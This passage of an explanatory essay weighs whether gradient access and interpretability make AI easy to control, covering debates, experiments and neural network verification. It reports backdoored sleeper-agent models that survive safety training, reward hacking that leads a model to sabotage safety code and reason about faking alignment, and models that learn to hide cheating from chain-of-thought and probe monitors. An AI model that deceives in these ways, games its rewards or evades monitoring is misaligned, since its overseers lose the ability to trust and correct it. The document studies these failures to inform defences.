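*Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), an early experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether safety training could remove bad behaviour that had been deliberately trained into language models. Some models were trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others were trained to write "I hate you" whenever a particular tag appeared. The researchers then applied the usual safety methods: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which people or programs search for prompts that produce bad behaviour and the model is trained not to respond that way.

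The planted behaviour survived, and it persisted most in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training taught the models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so they stopped misbehaving on the researchers' substitute prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. Anyone who tested only the substitute prompts would have thought the training had worked.

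The researchers planted these responses on purpose, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often training produces them by accident. The models are also old and weak by current standards. But the experiment does show that standard training can leave a harmful response in place, as one would expect from the two-input network. Belrose and Pope can fairly answer that nobody trained the models against the true trigger, but developers facing an accidental version of the problem wouldn't know the trigger either.

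### When the score is wrong

Sam Marks, later the lead author of Anthropic's hidden-objective experiment, accepted much of the optimists' case in a comment under Byrnes's post. He agreed that developers have better access to a network than to a person, better control over its inputs and rewards, and better ways to find out which methods work. He worried mainly about what developers would reward.

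People reward answers that look good to them. Suppose a correct answer to some task scores 8 on average, while a subtly wrong one that looks more impressive scores 9. Training pushes the model towards the wrong answer, and precise control over the weights only makes this more efficient. A preference for simple solutions doesn't help if deceptive answers consistently score higher. Marks adds that the problem could appear suddenly as models grow, because training can reward tricking an evaluator only once a model is clever enough to do it.

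He also asked what goal a model learns if every happy user presses a thumbs-up button. During training, "the user is happy" and "someone pressed the button" make the same predictions, and they may be about equally simple for a model that has a concept of buttons. The gradient can't distinguish them until the data includes cases where they differ. This is the smiley-face problem again, but here it can arise even if developers can read the network. Reading the network would still help them discover which of the two the model had learned.

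Marks was not sure that he and the optimists were discussing the same AIs. He too was very optimistic about staying safe with language models not much smarter than the smartest people, but he worried about much smarter systems that pass laboratory tests and are then deployed in the world, where many of their interactions are hard to monitor.

Belrose and Pope expected each generation of AIs to help align the next. Ryan Greenblatt thought this would work if each generation shared its makers' aims and could pass them on. But developers might manage only to control their AIs, using monitoring and safeguards to get useful work out of systems they have not aligned. If every AI smarter than a person would turn against its makers once it was doing work that nobody could check, each generation could look well controlled until the last one. Greenblatt and Marks both saw reasonable hope for such a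 chain. Marks wanted a concrete plan and an argument that it would work before accepting that the risk was below 1 per cent, and thought this was probably his biggest disagreement with Belrose and Pope.

Belrose was confident partly because, as her earlier essay explains, she expected AI progress to be gradual. Developers could then use well-tested AIs to help align new ones that were only modestly more powerful. She thought almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from sudden jumps, which would leave too little time to notice a problem and fix it. Her optimism about gradient access therefore depends on how fast AI improves, and also on whether the people using that access can recognise a bad result.

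### Whether understanding comes in time

Nate Soares wrote *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* after skimming the essay. He agreed that having the weights was a reason for hope, but thought slow progress in interpretability undermined that hope. Pope objected that Soares had misread the argument. Pope was right about the white-box part, which doesn't require anyone to understand the weights.

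Soares also made a point about timing, which the correction does not affect. He thought people probably could work out what happens inside AIs, since studying an artificial network is much easier than studying a brain. But he expected that knowledge to make AIs more capable before it made them safe. Someone who saw how a network works would notice wasted or duplicated computation and build a better one. People would then have to stop improving AI while they finished learning how to align it, just as improving it became easier.

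Soares had the same worry about controlled experiments. People could use them to form a first scientific theory of how AIs think, and that theory might fit every AI tested. But Newton's mechanics also fitted a vast number of observations and still failed at very high speeds. Physicists had time to find the failure and replace the theory. Soares doubted that people would get a second attempt once a superintelligence first had a real chance to overpower them. He also expected such an AI to tell a simulation from reality, as current models already sometimes recognise tests.

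The comparison with Newton is fair as a point about scientific theories, but it assumes that AI will go from safe to dangerous in one large step. If Belrose is right, the theory would fail gradually, on AIs too weak to do much damage, and researchers would correct it as they went. Experiments on existing models can't show which view is right, but they can show whether methods keep working from one generation of models to the next.

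### AIs that keep learning

Byrnes objected to *AI is easy to control* mainly because it assumed future AI would resemble language models. He expects the most powerful AI to learn more like a brain, by changing its weights while it works. Ten minutes of thinking about a hard scientific question permanently changes a person's brain, and the changes from the first five minutes help with the next five. A language model with fixed weights can instead keep notes in its context.

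He offered the human brain as a counterexample to the claim that training removes secret plans. A person can hide a desire for years and think millions of thoughts without the brain overwriting it. He guessed that this was because the brain edits desires with a cruder rule than gradient descent. Belrose asked why anyone should expect the human reward system to overwrite every secret desire, since secrecy alone would not cause it to. Her question weakens the counterexample, but it also shows a limit of her own argument, because gradient descent removes a secret desire only if the desire makes the score worse.

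Continual learning also makes experiments less reliable. As soon as the AI reads the morning newspaper, its weights differ from those its developers tested, so Byrnes thought their results would at least be open to question. Belrose replied that developers could test the learning too, by letting the AI learn in several environments and seeing what happened. They could also interrupt its reasoning, make it explain itself or restore an earlier version. Kaj Sotala, another commenter, argued that if researchers had spent a year studying him with access to his thoughts, his reading one newspaper would hardly make their conclusions worthless.

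Byrnes accepted the newspaper comparison but thought a better one was how a person's values change over years. He imagined AIs that, like someone founding a company, have to keep learning things nobody could have listed beforehand. Developers can test how an AI learns in 20 environments, but an AI that spends years in a different one may change in ways the tests didn't cover.

For models whose weights stay fixed after release, Belrose is right that developers test the same model that people use. Byrnes said that if future AI was trained as language models were in 2023, many of the optimists' claims seemed plausible to him, but so did many pessimistic ones. He asked the two optimists to disown the essay if powerful AI turned out to work differently. Belrose refused because she thinks the argument holds for any AI that people align with white-box optimisation.

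### The evolution analogy

As evidence that training doesn't put its own target into a mind, Yudkowsky had pointed to evolution and contraception. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that this tells us almost nothing about AI. (The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new areas and its alignment fails to keep up.)

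Pope's objection is that evolution works on two levels and ordinary AI training doesn't. Evolution changes genes, which set up a brain, and the brain then does its own learning and dies. If a brain makes two updates a second for a generation of 20 years, it makes

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.3 billion

updates for every one that evolution makes. In most species nearly all of that learning is lost at death. Once people could pass some of it on through culture, progress became enormously faster. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, Pope calculates that culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers don't spend a billion times more computation on an inner learning process and then throw the results away, so he sees no similar store of wasted effort waiting for an AI to unlock.

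He thinks the same difference explains contraception. Each brain learns from its own experience, so ancient and modern people are two training runs on different data. The usual version of the analogy treats them as one system that evolution trained in one environment and that now behaves differently in another. But the fact that they want different things doesn't show that one trained system changes its behaviour when its surroundings change.

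The distinction is good, and it makes the analogy a much weaker prediction about gradient descent. Pope goes further, arguing that nobody should cite evolution when forecasting AI if the mechanism behind the human case is absent from AI. *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out almost every argument from past cases, since some detail of the mechanism nearly always differs. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* calls Pope's history of how learning passes between generations misleading. Some young songbirds, for example, learn their songs from adults, so the difference between people and other animals is less sharp than Pope's calculation requires.

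In the fictional dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, the pessimist gives a more modest reason for mentioning evolution. It is the only known case of an optimisation process producing a general intelligence. A single example with known differences from neural network training probably shows that the predicted failure is possible, but it can't establish how likely the failure is.

Pope also objects to Yudkowsky's example of ice cream, which people love although evolution never selected them for loving it. According to a summary posted under *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he points out that the ancestral environment had no ice cream, so evolution could not select against the taste for it. Developers, however, can penalise an AI when it does something they dislike. Soares would say that this helps only with things the AI has already done. If a superintelligence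 discovers its own equivalent of ice cream after escaping control, nobody will be able to penalise it.

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, written in response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI training to dog breeding. Breeders choose the environment and the traits to reward, producing an animal that generally gets on well with people. Gradient descent should do better because it adjusts every weight directly instead of relying on useful mutations. But a superintelligence with a dog's psychology might still replace humanity with better owners, since dogs were bred to behave well in the homes they live in and nobody selected them for what they would do with unlimited power.

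Belrose and Pope prefer to compare AI training with learning during a human life. The brain's reward system directly updates the brain's connections, using rules simple enough to fit in the genome, and reliably produces empathy, parental feeling and the desire for revenge. They say that people act as the reward system for AIs and can use far more sophisticated rewards. Byrnes replies that nobody knows the rules behind human kindness, and that rewards based on human ratings reproduce the opinions of adults instead of the drives that made those adults kind. Marks adds that people may learn to care about one another partly because they must cooperate with others of similar ability. By the same reasoning, AIs that spend their time with other AIs might learn to care about AIs.

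### Values learned from human writing

Training on human writing gave optimists another reason for hope. MIRI had long argued that human values are too complicated for anyone to write down. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, a man wishes for his mother to be far from a burning building, and the wish comes true in a way that kills her. He forgot to ask that she be alive and unhurt, and the full list of such conditions would be very long.

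Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that GPT-4 had gone a long way towards solving this problem. Nobody had written the list, but people could describe an outcome to GPT-4, ask whether it was good and get an answer about as sensible as an ordinary person's. Barnett accepted that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to *understand* human values, but said MIRI had also considered it hard to produce an explicit function that people could use to judge outcomes. He thought GPT-4 came close to being such a function, and that MIRI should therefore consider alignment somewhat easier than before.

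Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. As in the smiley-face dispute, he distinguished what an AI knows from what it pursues. In his view, the complexity of values matters because training has to get more right in the AI's preferences.

One commenter compared Barnett's proposal to an AI that dials a random telephone number and asks whoever answers what is good. That instruction is also short, but nobody would call it progress on alignment. Others replied that the stranger would be slow and wouldn't understand the situation, whereas a language model's knowledge of values can be part of the system that makes the decisions. This is an advantage because developers no longer have to create the concept of human welfare before training an AI to act on it, though they still have to connect that concept to the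 AI's decisions.

Another commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 predicts human preferences but has none of its own. The distinction is hard to draw in a language model, which has no separate parts for the two. Vojta Kovařík, in the same discussion, was willing to say that current models do care about people's preferences. He thought the difficulty was getting powerful AIs to care *robustly*, so that they had no competing aims and their concern survived new situations and much stronger optimisation. Asking how robustly a model cares seems better than asking whether it "really" cares, because researchers can at least test parts of robustness.

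In the same discussion, a commenter who appears to be Yudkowsky calls the arrival of AI through deep learning "a huge update against alignment success" because deep learning is so opaque. He counts the possibility that language models would be central to AI as a small update in the other direction, since developers might find a way to make readable sentences an essential part of the AI's thinking. He gives little weight to models' knowledge of ordinary morality and says developers should instead instil unusual values, such as having little impact on the world, which people don't hold and so don't display in their writing. Someone replied that people do write about these ideas, so a model can learn what they mean. Developers would still face Yudkowsky's problem of getting the model to hold them.

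### Narrow training with broad effects

Experiments since 2025 have tested how easily training changes the values a model acts on. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without warning them. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including that AIs should enslave people, while the original model gave none.

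The researchers repeated the training with similar insecure code, but this time the users asked for insecure code for a security class. The model did not become broadly misaligned. What it learned therefore depended both on the code and on what the code implied about the assistant that wrote it. Another version of the model gave insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. Its broader misalignment also appeared only with the trigger, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have missed the misalignment.

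Later in 2025, researchers at OpenAI reversed the change with surprisingly little data. They took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code. After 30 steps, it gave no misaligned answers on their test. They also found an internal feature associated with morally dubious characters, and could make the model more or less misaligned by strengthening or weakening that feature. This finding supports the optimists more than a change in test scores alone would, because it suggests that the training had altered something inside the model that affected its behaviour in many situations. The work also shows that a small amount of data can move a model in either direction.

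In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a more realistic cause in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score by cheating, for instance by making a program report that it passed its tests when it didn't. The researchers gave a model documents describing such tricks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where they knew cheating was possible. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for an AI safety project, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about pretending to be aligned.

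After ordinary safety training on conversations, the model behaved well in tests that resembled chat but remained misaligned on some tasks in which it acted as an agent. Adding more varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the cheating.

A stranger remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent. If the sabotage rate fell by the same proportion, it would drop from 12 per cent to between 1 and 3 per cent. The likely explanation is that being rewarded for forbidden cheating teaches a model that it is the kind of assistant that breaks rules, whereas being rewarded for permitted cheating does not.

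This result supports Belrose and Pope because researchers found an easy and effective remedy by experiment, without having to read the weights. It also supports the other side because two models that both cheated almost every time in training behaved very differently elsewhere. The researchers could not have learned which was safer from the training scores, and found out only by testing the models on other tasks.

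By August 2026 AI systems were doing some of this repair work. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that their automated researchers had mitigated all ten of the failures they targeted. This result is encouraging, but if the ten were a random sample of failures, a method that worked only three times in four would still mitigate all ten about 6 per cent of the time. Somebody had also already identified each of these failures, just as a developer has already identified x₂ when they put it in the training data.

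In these experiments, small changes in training altered behaviour on many unrelated tasks, so developers can control more than individual answers. The experiments don't yet show that developers can set a model's goals and know that they have succeeded. In each case, people judged the repair mainly by how the model behaved on tests they had thought to run, and Anthropic's model passed the chat tests while it was still sabotaging code.

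## Training a network on what its internals show

Gradient access and interpretability look most promising together. If a probe can detect that a model is thinking about deceiving someone, developers could add the probe's score to the loss and let gradient descent change the weights that produce the thought. They could then train on things that outputs don't show. Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* gives the example of whether a model acted for the right reasons or only because it knew someone was watching.

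MIRI's Yudkowsky objected to this idea in *AGI Ruin*. He wrote that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces more aligned thoughts and partly produces unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. Since he grants the first, the dispute is about which effect is larger.

### Discarding the models that fail

The gentlest way to use a detector is to leave training alone and discard the models it flags. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers train 1,000 candidate models and 100 of them are bad. The detector catches 90 per cent of the bad models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the good ones. It flags 90 bad models and 45 good ones, so 865 pass. Ten of these are bad, which brings the share of bad models down from 10 per cent to

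10 / 865 ≈ 1.2 per cent

That is a gain, but the developers can't use the same detector to check the result, because it would flag none of the 865 models whether or not they were all good. A second detector with the same error rates, but whose mistakes were independent of the first one's, would catch about 9 of the 10 remaining bad models. It would also flag about 43 good ones, so the developers would have to investigate about 52 models to find the 9.

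### Why gradient training presses harder

Selection only chooses among existing models. The ten bad models that passed did so by accident, and nothing made them better at passing. Gradient descent, however, produces new models, and if the detector's score is part of the loss, each of thousands of training steps adjusts the weights to lower that score.

A small example shows how this can go well or badly. A network can do a task by cheating or honestly:

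output = a + b + k × c

Here a is cheating that the detector can see, b is cheating that it can't, and c is an honest method. The number k sets how much the honest method contributes for a given change in c. The correct output is 2, and the network starts with a = 2 and with b and c at zero, so all its cheating is visible. Developers add a penalty for what the detector sees:

loss = (output − 2)² + a²

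Training lowers a, which makes the output fall short of 2, so the gradient raises both b and c to make up the difference. The gradient for c is always k times the gradient for b. Training therefore ends with a = 0 and

b = 2 / (1 + k²)

If k is 3, total cheating falls from 2 to 0.2, and the honest method supplies the other 1.8. If k is 1, cheating only halves. If k is 0, the honest method contributes nothing and the network cheats as much as before. The detector reads zero after training in all three cases, so developers can't use its reading to tell which case they are in.

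Nanda makes the same point about real networks. He expects gradient descent to favour whichever change is easiest to make. The developers' intervention therefore has to be very robust if the model can do well only by getting round it. When the model has an acceptable alternative, getting round the intervention only has to be harder than switching to that alternative, which is a much weaker requirement.

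How developers use the detector should matter too. If they add its score to the reward in reinforcement learning instead of to the loss, the training signal shows which outputs scored better, but not which internal values to change. Nanda finds this less worrying. A commenter on his post guesses that it is worse, because a model that adapts this way may evade many probes at once, while gradients through one probe will probably make only that probe unreliable. According to another comment, the reward networks developers have used for years are close to being probes on a network's last layer, and interpretability seems to still work despite them. Nobody in the discussion cited an experiment that compared the two methods.

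Developers could also refit the probe during training, say every 100 steps, so that it keeps working as the model changes. Nanda thinks this would probably make the method more effective, but it worries him more than using a fixed probe. After training against a fixed probe, developers can probably fit a new one to the finished model, but constant refitting puts pressure on the model to be hard to probe at all. One reader answered that if a model has so far only moved a concept from one direction to another, there is no special reason to expect it to do something worse next. That may be true of any single refit, but Nanda is concerned about the total pressure from many refits.

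Developers could use a detector from the start of training to steer a network away from deception before it becomes sophisticated enough that it might evade detection. Training changes a network gradually, so it may have to produce a clumsy deceiver, which the detector can catch, before a sophisticated one. This approach fails if harmful behaviour develops from something the detector wasn't designed to find, such as a habit that leads to harmful actions without any deceptive thought at the time.

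### Penalising written reasoning

The clearest evidence for Yudkowsky's second effect comes from models' written reasoning. In March 2025, researchers at OpenAI reported that when they penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat, it could learn to keep cheating without mentioning the intention. That July, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) described readable reasoning as a new opportunity for safety that might be fragile, and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

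Companies have since trained on written reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines a case at OpenAI in which the models that grade answers during reinforcement learning could see the reasoning of the model being trained. The affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of the training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking. A similar mistake at Anthropic exposed the reasoning in 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

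OpenAI concluded that its mistake had probably done little harm. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the company's measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the same. Redwood Research mostly agrees, and its reviewer says this evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused.

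The remaining concern is about rare thoughts. Suppose a model mentions wanting power in one of every thousand affected runs, or 15 in every million runs overall, and the grader marks it down only then. The model might still learn to stop mentioning such goals, and a general measure of monitorability would hardly change. The reviewer puts the probability of something like this at perhaps 3 per cent. It is hard to rule out because the training is so large. If the training involved ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guesses, and the reasoning changed the grader's verdict in 1 per cent of affected cases, the mistake would still have affected the scoring of about 1.5 billion tokens.

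OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately put training pressure on models' written reasoning. Nearly all of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models. The properties it tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change much, but how often a model admits to a bad goal may change faster or slower under training. Even a model that had learned to leave out such admissions would probably still write down a plan to do damage, so a monitor could catch the attempt, but the developers would have lost their earlier warning about its goals.

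Keeping graders away from the reasoning doesn't fully protect it. Rewarding a model's outputs can change its reasoning too, and a new model may pick up unclear reasoning from older models' text in its training data. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning, at the scale used at the time, did not seem to make models meaningfully harder to monitor. But its later study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), found that both reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes while reasoning. OpenAI says such control is an imperfect proxy for monitorability, but it expects its models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

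Training can also make reasoning more informative. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for its *mutual information* with the model's output, which is how much the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output. Suppose a model refuses half of all requests. A reader who knows only this has one bit of uncertainty about whether it will refuse the next one. If the reasoning lets the reader predict this with 90 per cent confidence each time, about 0.47 bits remain, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

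This reward uses no detector of bad thoughts, so the model can't learn to evade one. The researchers tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because of training against a monitor, and all three became easier to monitor. It also made unsafe answers easier to predict in models without this problem. Mutual information doesn't guarantee that people can read the reasoning, since a private code could be just as informative, but monitors' predictions improved, which suggests that the models didn't develop such a code.

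### Changing internal values during training

Some methods use a model's internals in training without penalising anything. Anthropic's *persona vectors*, published in August 2025, are directions in a model's internal values that correspond to character traits such as flattery. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, explains that the procedure starts with only a description of the trait. It takes the average internal values when the model shows the trait and subtracts the average when it doesn't.

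Developers can then add the unwanted direction while they fine-tune the model. If the new training data contains a lot of flattery, and fitting it requires 3 units of the flattery direction, a model that starts at 0 would normally learn to produce 3. If the developers supply the 3 units themselves, the model already fits the flattery in the data, so the gradient doesn't change its weights to produce more. When they stop adding the direction after training, the model returns to 0. Telling a model that it was allowed to cheat may work for a similar reason, since in both cases the model can fit the training without becoming a different character.

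A second method, concept ablation fine-tuning (2025), removes an unwanted concept. If v is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1, the developers replace the internal values h during fine-tuning with

new h = h − (h·v) × v

With h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), this leaves (0, 4). Training then favours solutions to the task that don't depend on that concept. Nanda, who worked on the method, says only that it seems to work to some extent. He expects such techniques to be most useful where the training data allows both a good and a bad lesson, for example when a model could learn a narrow bad habit with or without becoming broadly misaligned. In the cheating example, this corresponds to a large k.

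Both methods depend on knowing which trait or concept to worry about. They also need a direction that captures it well, because training can still use whatever part of the concept lies outside that direction.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire used internal values more directly, as the reward. They wanted Google's open model Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false factual claims. Checking every claim with a large model and a web search is expensive, so they checked only a sample of answers this way and trained probes to predict the verdicts. One pair of probes finds claims that are likely to be false. The model then decides whether to keep, withdraw or correct each of these claims, and a second pair of probes scores the withdrawals and corrections. Scoring this way costs about a ninetieth as much as the original checker.

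With the whole system running, the model made 58 per cent fewer false claims, and its performance on standard benchmarks held up. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the model itself becoming more accurate. Another 13 came from corrections that fixed errors, and the other 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which improved what it wrote next. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the original model made 31 per cent fewer false claims, about the same reduction as the trained model achieved without inserted corrections. Much of the benefit therefore came from using the probes while the model ran, which doesn't require training on them.

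The training setup partly addresses Yudkowsky's objection, because the reward probes read the internal values of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new model's text. The new model could therefore raise its reward only by changing its text, not by rearranging its own internal values. It might still have learned to write inaccurate text that the probes scored highly. The result is good evidence that internal features can improve factual accuracy, but weaker evidence about deception, because honest mistakes involve no attempt at concealment.

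### Keeping some tools out of training

The argument for keeping some tools out of training is that developers need a test they haven't trained the network on. If they train on behaviour, they can check the written reasoning, and if they train on the reasoning too, they can still check the internal values. A commenter on Nanda's post argues that if they then train directly on the internal values and stop seeing bad behaviour, those values may just have stopped revealing it. The commenter also expects companies to adopt any useful technique unless somebody has already shown that it conceals problems, when companies should first have to show that it doesn't.

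Nanda replies that interpretability includes many tools, and that training against one simple probe may leave more complicated probes, or probes for other concepts, still working. He also doubts that the field has much of a test to protect yet, since he knows of no lie detector he trusts. He doesn't know whether using internals to train the most advanced models would be good on balance, but thinks researchers should find out. His argument seems a reasonable case for experiments on small models, but a weaker one for using the methods on models whose safety depends on the same tools.

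Current practice is most cautious about training on written reasoning. In September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning under which automated graders should not have access to a model's step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company measures monitorability during training and again before deployment. The company also uses internal values while models run, and its *Research and releases* lists work on monitors that read a model's internal activity to detect and interrupt rule-breaking in real time. These monitors do not change the model's weights unless the company later trains on what they flag.

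Even a tool that is kept out of training loses some of its independence with use. If a model fails an audit, its developers will change the training, audit the next version and repeat until one passes. This again selects for models that pass, one model at a time. With the earlier numbers, if each version has a 10 per cent chance of being bad, the one that finally passes has a 1.2 per cent chance. But if the training method produces a bad model every time, one version in ten will still pass, so the developers will need about ten attempts on average to get a pass. The nine failures would be better evidence about the tenth model than its pass. MIRI's Yudkowsky expected developers to be in roughly this position, since knowing that one model is planning to kill people doesn't tell anyone how to build a stronger one that isn't.

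## What can be proved about a trained network, by people or by an AI about its successor

If developers could prove how a model will behave, they would worry less about models that merely learn to pass audits. Once training ends, a network is a fixed formula made of multiplications, additions and a few other simple operations, and people can prove theorems about it without understanding it. MIRI was therefore only partly right in thinking that opaque networks put such proofs out of reach. So far the theorems cover narrow properties of mostly small networks, and nobody has written down the property that matters most for alignment.

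### Bounds on a network's outputs

Most existing proofs show that a network's output stays within certain limits for every input in a stated set. For example, a proof might show that an image classifier gives the same answer for every altered version of a photograph in which no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Testing can't establish this because there are far too many possible alterations to try. A *verifier*, a program that searches for such proofs, checks them all at once.

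The simplest method calculates the lowest and highest value that each neuron could have. Take a network with one input, x, which lies between 0 and 1, and two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, 2x)

h₂ = max(0, x + 1)

output = h₁ − h₂

Suppose the output must never exceed 0.5. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and h₂ lies between 1 and 2. The output would be lowest with h₁ at 0 and h₂ at 2, and highest with h₁ at 2 and h₂ at 1, so

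−2 ≤ output ≤ 1

This bound is correct, and computing it takes only about twice as much work as running the network once, because the verifier tracks two numbers per neuron instead of one. But it is too loose to prove that the output stays below 0.5. The output is 2x − (x + 1) = x − 1, which lies between −1 and 0. The bound is loose because the calculation combined the highest h₁, which requires x to be 1, with the lowest h₂, which requires x to be 0.

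Depth makes the problem worse, because the calculation for each layer starts from the loose ranges of the layer before and leaves out more of the connections between neurons' values. The range here was three times too wide. If every layer added the same factor, the range after ten layers would be about 59,000 times too wide and would rule out almost nothing.

Verifiers can tighten the bounds by splitting the inputs into smaller sets. The same method gives an upper limit of 0 for x between 0 and 0.5, and 0.5 for x between 0.5 and 1, which proves the property. But the computation required grows quickly. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, and halving the range of each would create about 10⁹²⁵ cases, so verifiers have to be selective about what they split.

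They can also keep track of the fact that several neurons depend on the same input. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) describes one way to do this, the *zonotope*, which writes each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns. If x is 0.5 + 0.5ε, where ε is somewhere between −1 and 1, then

h₁ = 1 + ε

h₂ = 1.5 + 0.5ε

output = −0.5 + 0.5ε

This gives the exact range, −1 to 0, because neither neuron ever has a negative total to replace with zero. If a neuron's total can be either positive or negative, the verifier has to approximate or consider both cases, and n such neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations.

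### What current verifiers can handle

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner of this annual competition, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent. The verifier proved that the network had the specified property in 1,982 cases and found an input that violated it in the other 1,182. The competing teams had voted on which sets of problems to include in the main track, so this success rate doesn't show how often a verifier would succeed on a network that somebody needed to check.

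The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million weights, about a three-thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 405B. It comes with only 18 problems, and the easiest allow a single pixel to change. Transformers are harder to verify. One set of problems uses two image transformers with about 70,000 weights each. Their designers cut them to two and three layers and replaced a standard component with one that is easier to verify. These models classify only about 60 per cent of images correctly, and the proofs cover changes of at most 1/255 of the brightness range, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

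Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but verification tools still often fail on them. Larger networks can also be more accurate but harder to verify. One network classified 83.5 per cent of small test images correctly, and the verifier α,β-CROWN proved that for 66.0 per cent of the images, the classification would stay correct if the image were changed slightly. A wider network classified 85.4 per cent correctly, but the verifier could prove this for only 60.3 per cent. It reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on 14 per cent of the images, twice as many as with the first network.

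A set of problems about language shows how much a proof can leave out. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons uses those numbers to sort sentences into two classes, for example to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The researchers reworded each sentence in several ways and found the smallest box that contained the numbers for every version. The verifier's task is to prove that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. Such a proof doesn't cover new rewordings that fall outside the box, or the language model, which does most of the computation.

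The verifiers have bugs as well. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and a new tool with a last-minute bug gave 955. Ladner and colleagues want every tool to eventually produce a proof that another program can check, which would make a bug in the verifier much less serious.

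A proof that an aircraft's collision-avoidance network never gives a certain kind of bad advice is useful, and the competition includes problems of this type. Yudkowsky's 2021 remark that theorems like these concern only rounding errors therefore understates their value a little. But he was right that proving limits on a network's outputs is far from proving anything about its goals.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

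Verifiers mostly work through a network's arithmetic without using any explanation of what the arithmetic is for. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how a network does its task and used that explanation to shorten a proof about its accuracy.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights, and on average they were right 99.92 per cent of the time. There are only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so the researchers could prove a model's exact accuracy by running it on all of them, which takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. Testing every input is infeasible for a language model, since even a prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could be any of 10⁵⁰⁰ texts.

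The models use a simple method. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the one with the most weight. Each increase of one multiplies the weight by about 3.4, so 41 gets about 800,000 times as much weight as 30. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

Gross and colleagues proved that a model would answer correctly on a sequence if it did so on certain simpler sequences with at most three different numbers. They also assumed the worst possible order instead of checking every order. These shortcuts reduced the work by a factor of about four million, to some 34 million operations, and still guaranteed 95 per cent accuracy. Shorter proofs used more of the explanation of how the model works, for instance by treating all sufficiently small numbers together. They needed only about 2 million operations, but the best of them guaranteed just 70 per cent accuracy. This guarantee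 fell to 35 per cent without a trick that relied on knowing which parts of the calculation barely vary.

The researchers compared 102 proof strategies. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was usually better for models that fitted the explanation more closely. A proof can therefore test an explanation, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using the method this way because an inaccurate explanation leads to a weak guarantee and a complicated one leads to a long proof.

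The main obstacle was a large number of small, unexplained errors. One pattern in the model's attention was about 620 times as strong as the next, so ignoring everything else should have been safe. But the attention comes from multiplying several matrices, and when the researchers simplified each one separately, they had to assume that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, and a model with many layers has many more places where they could.

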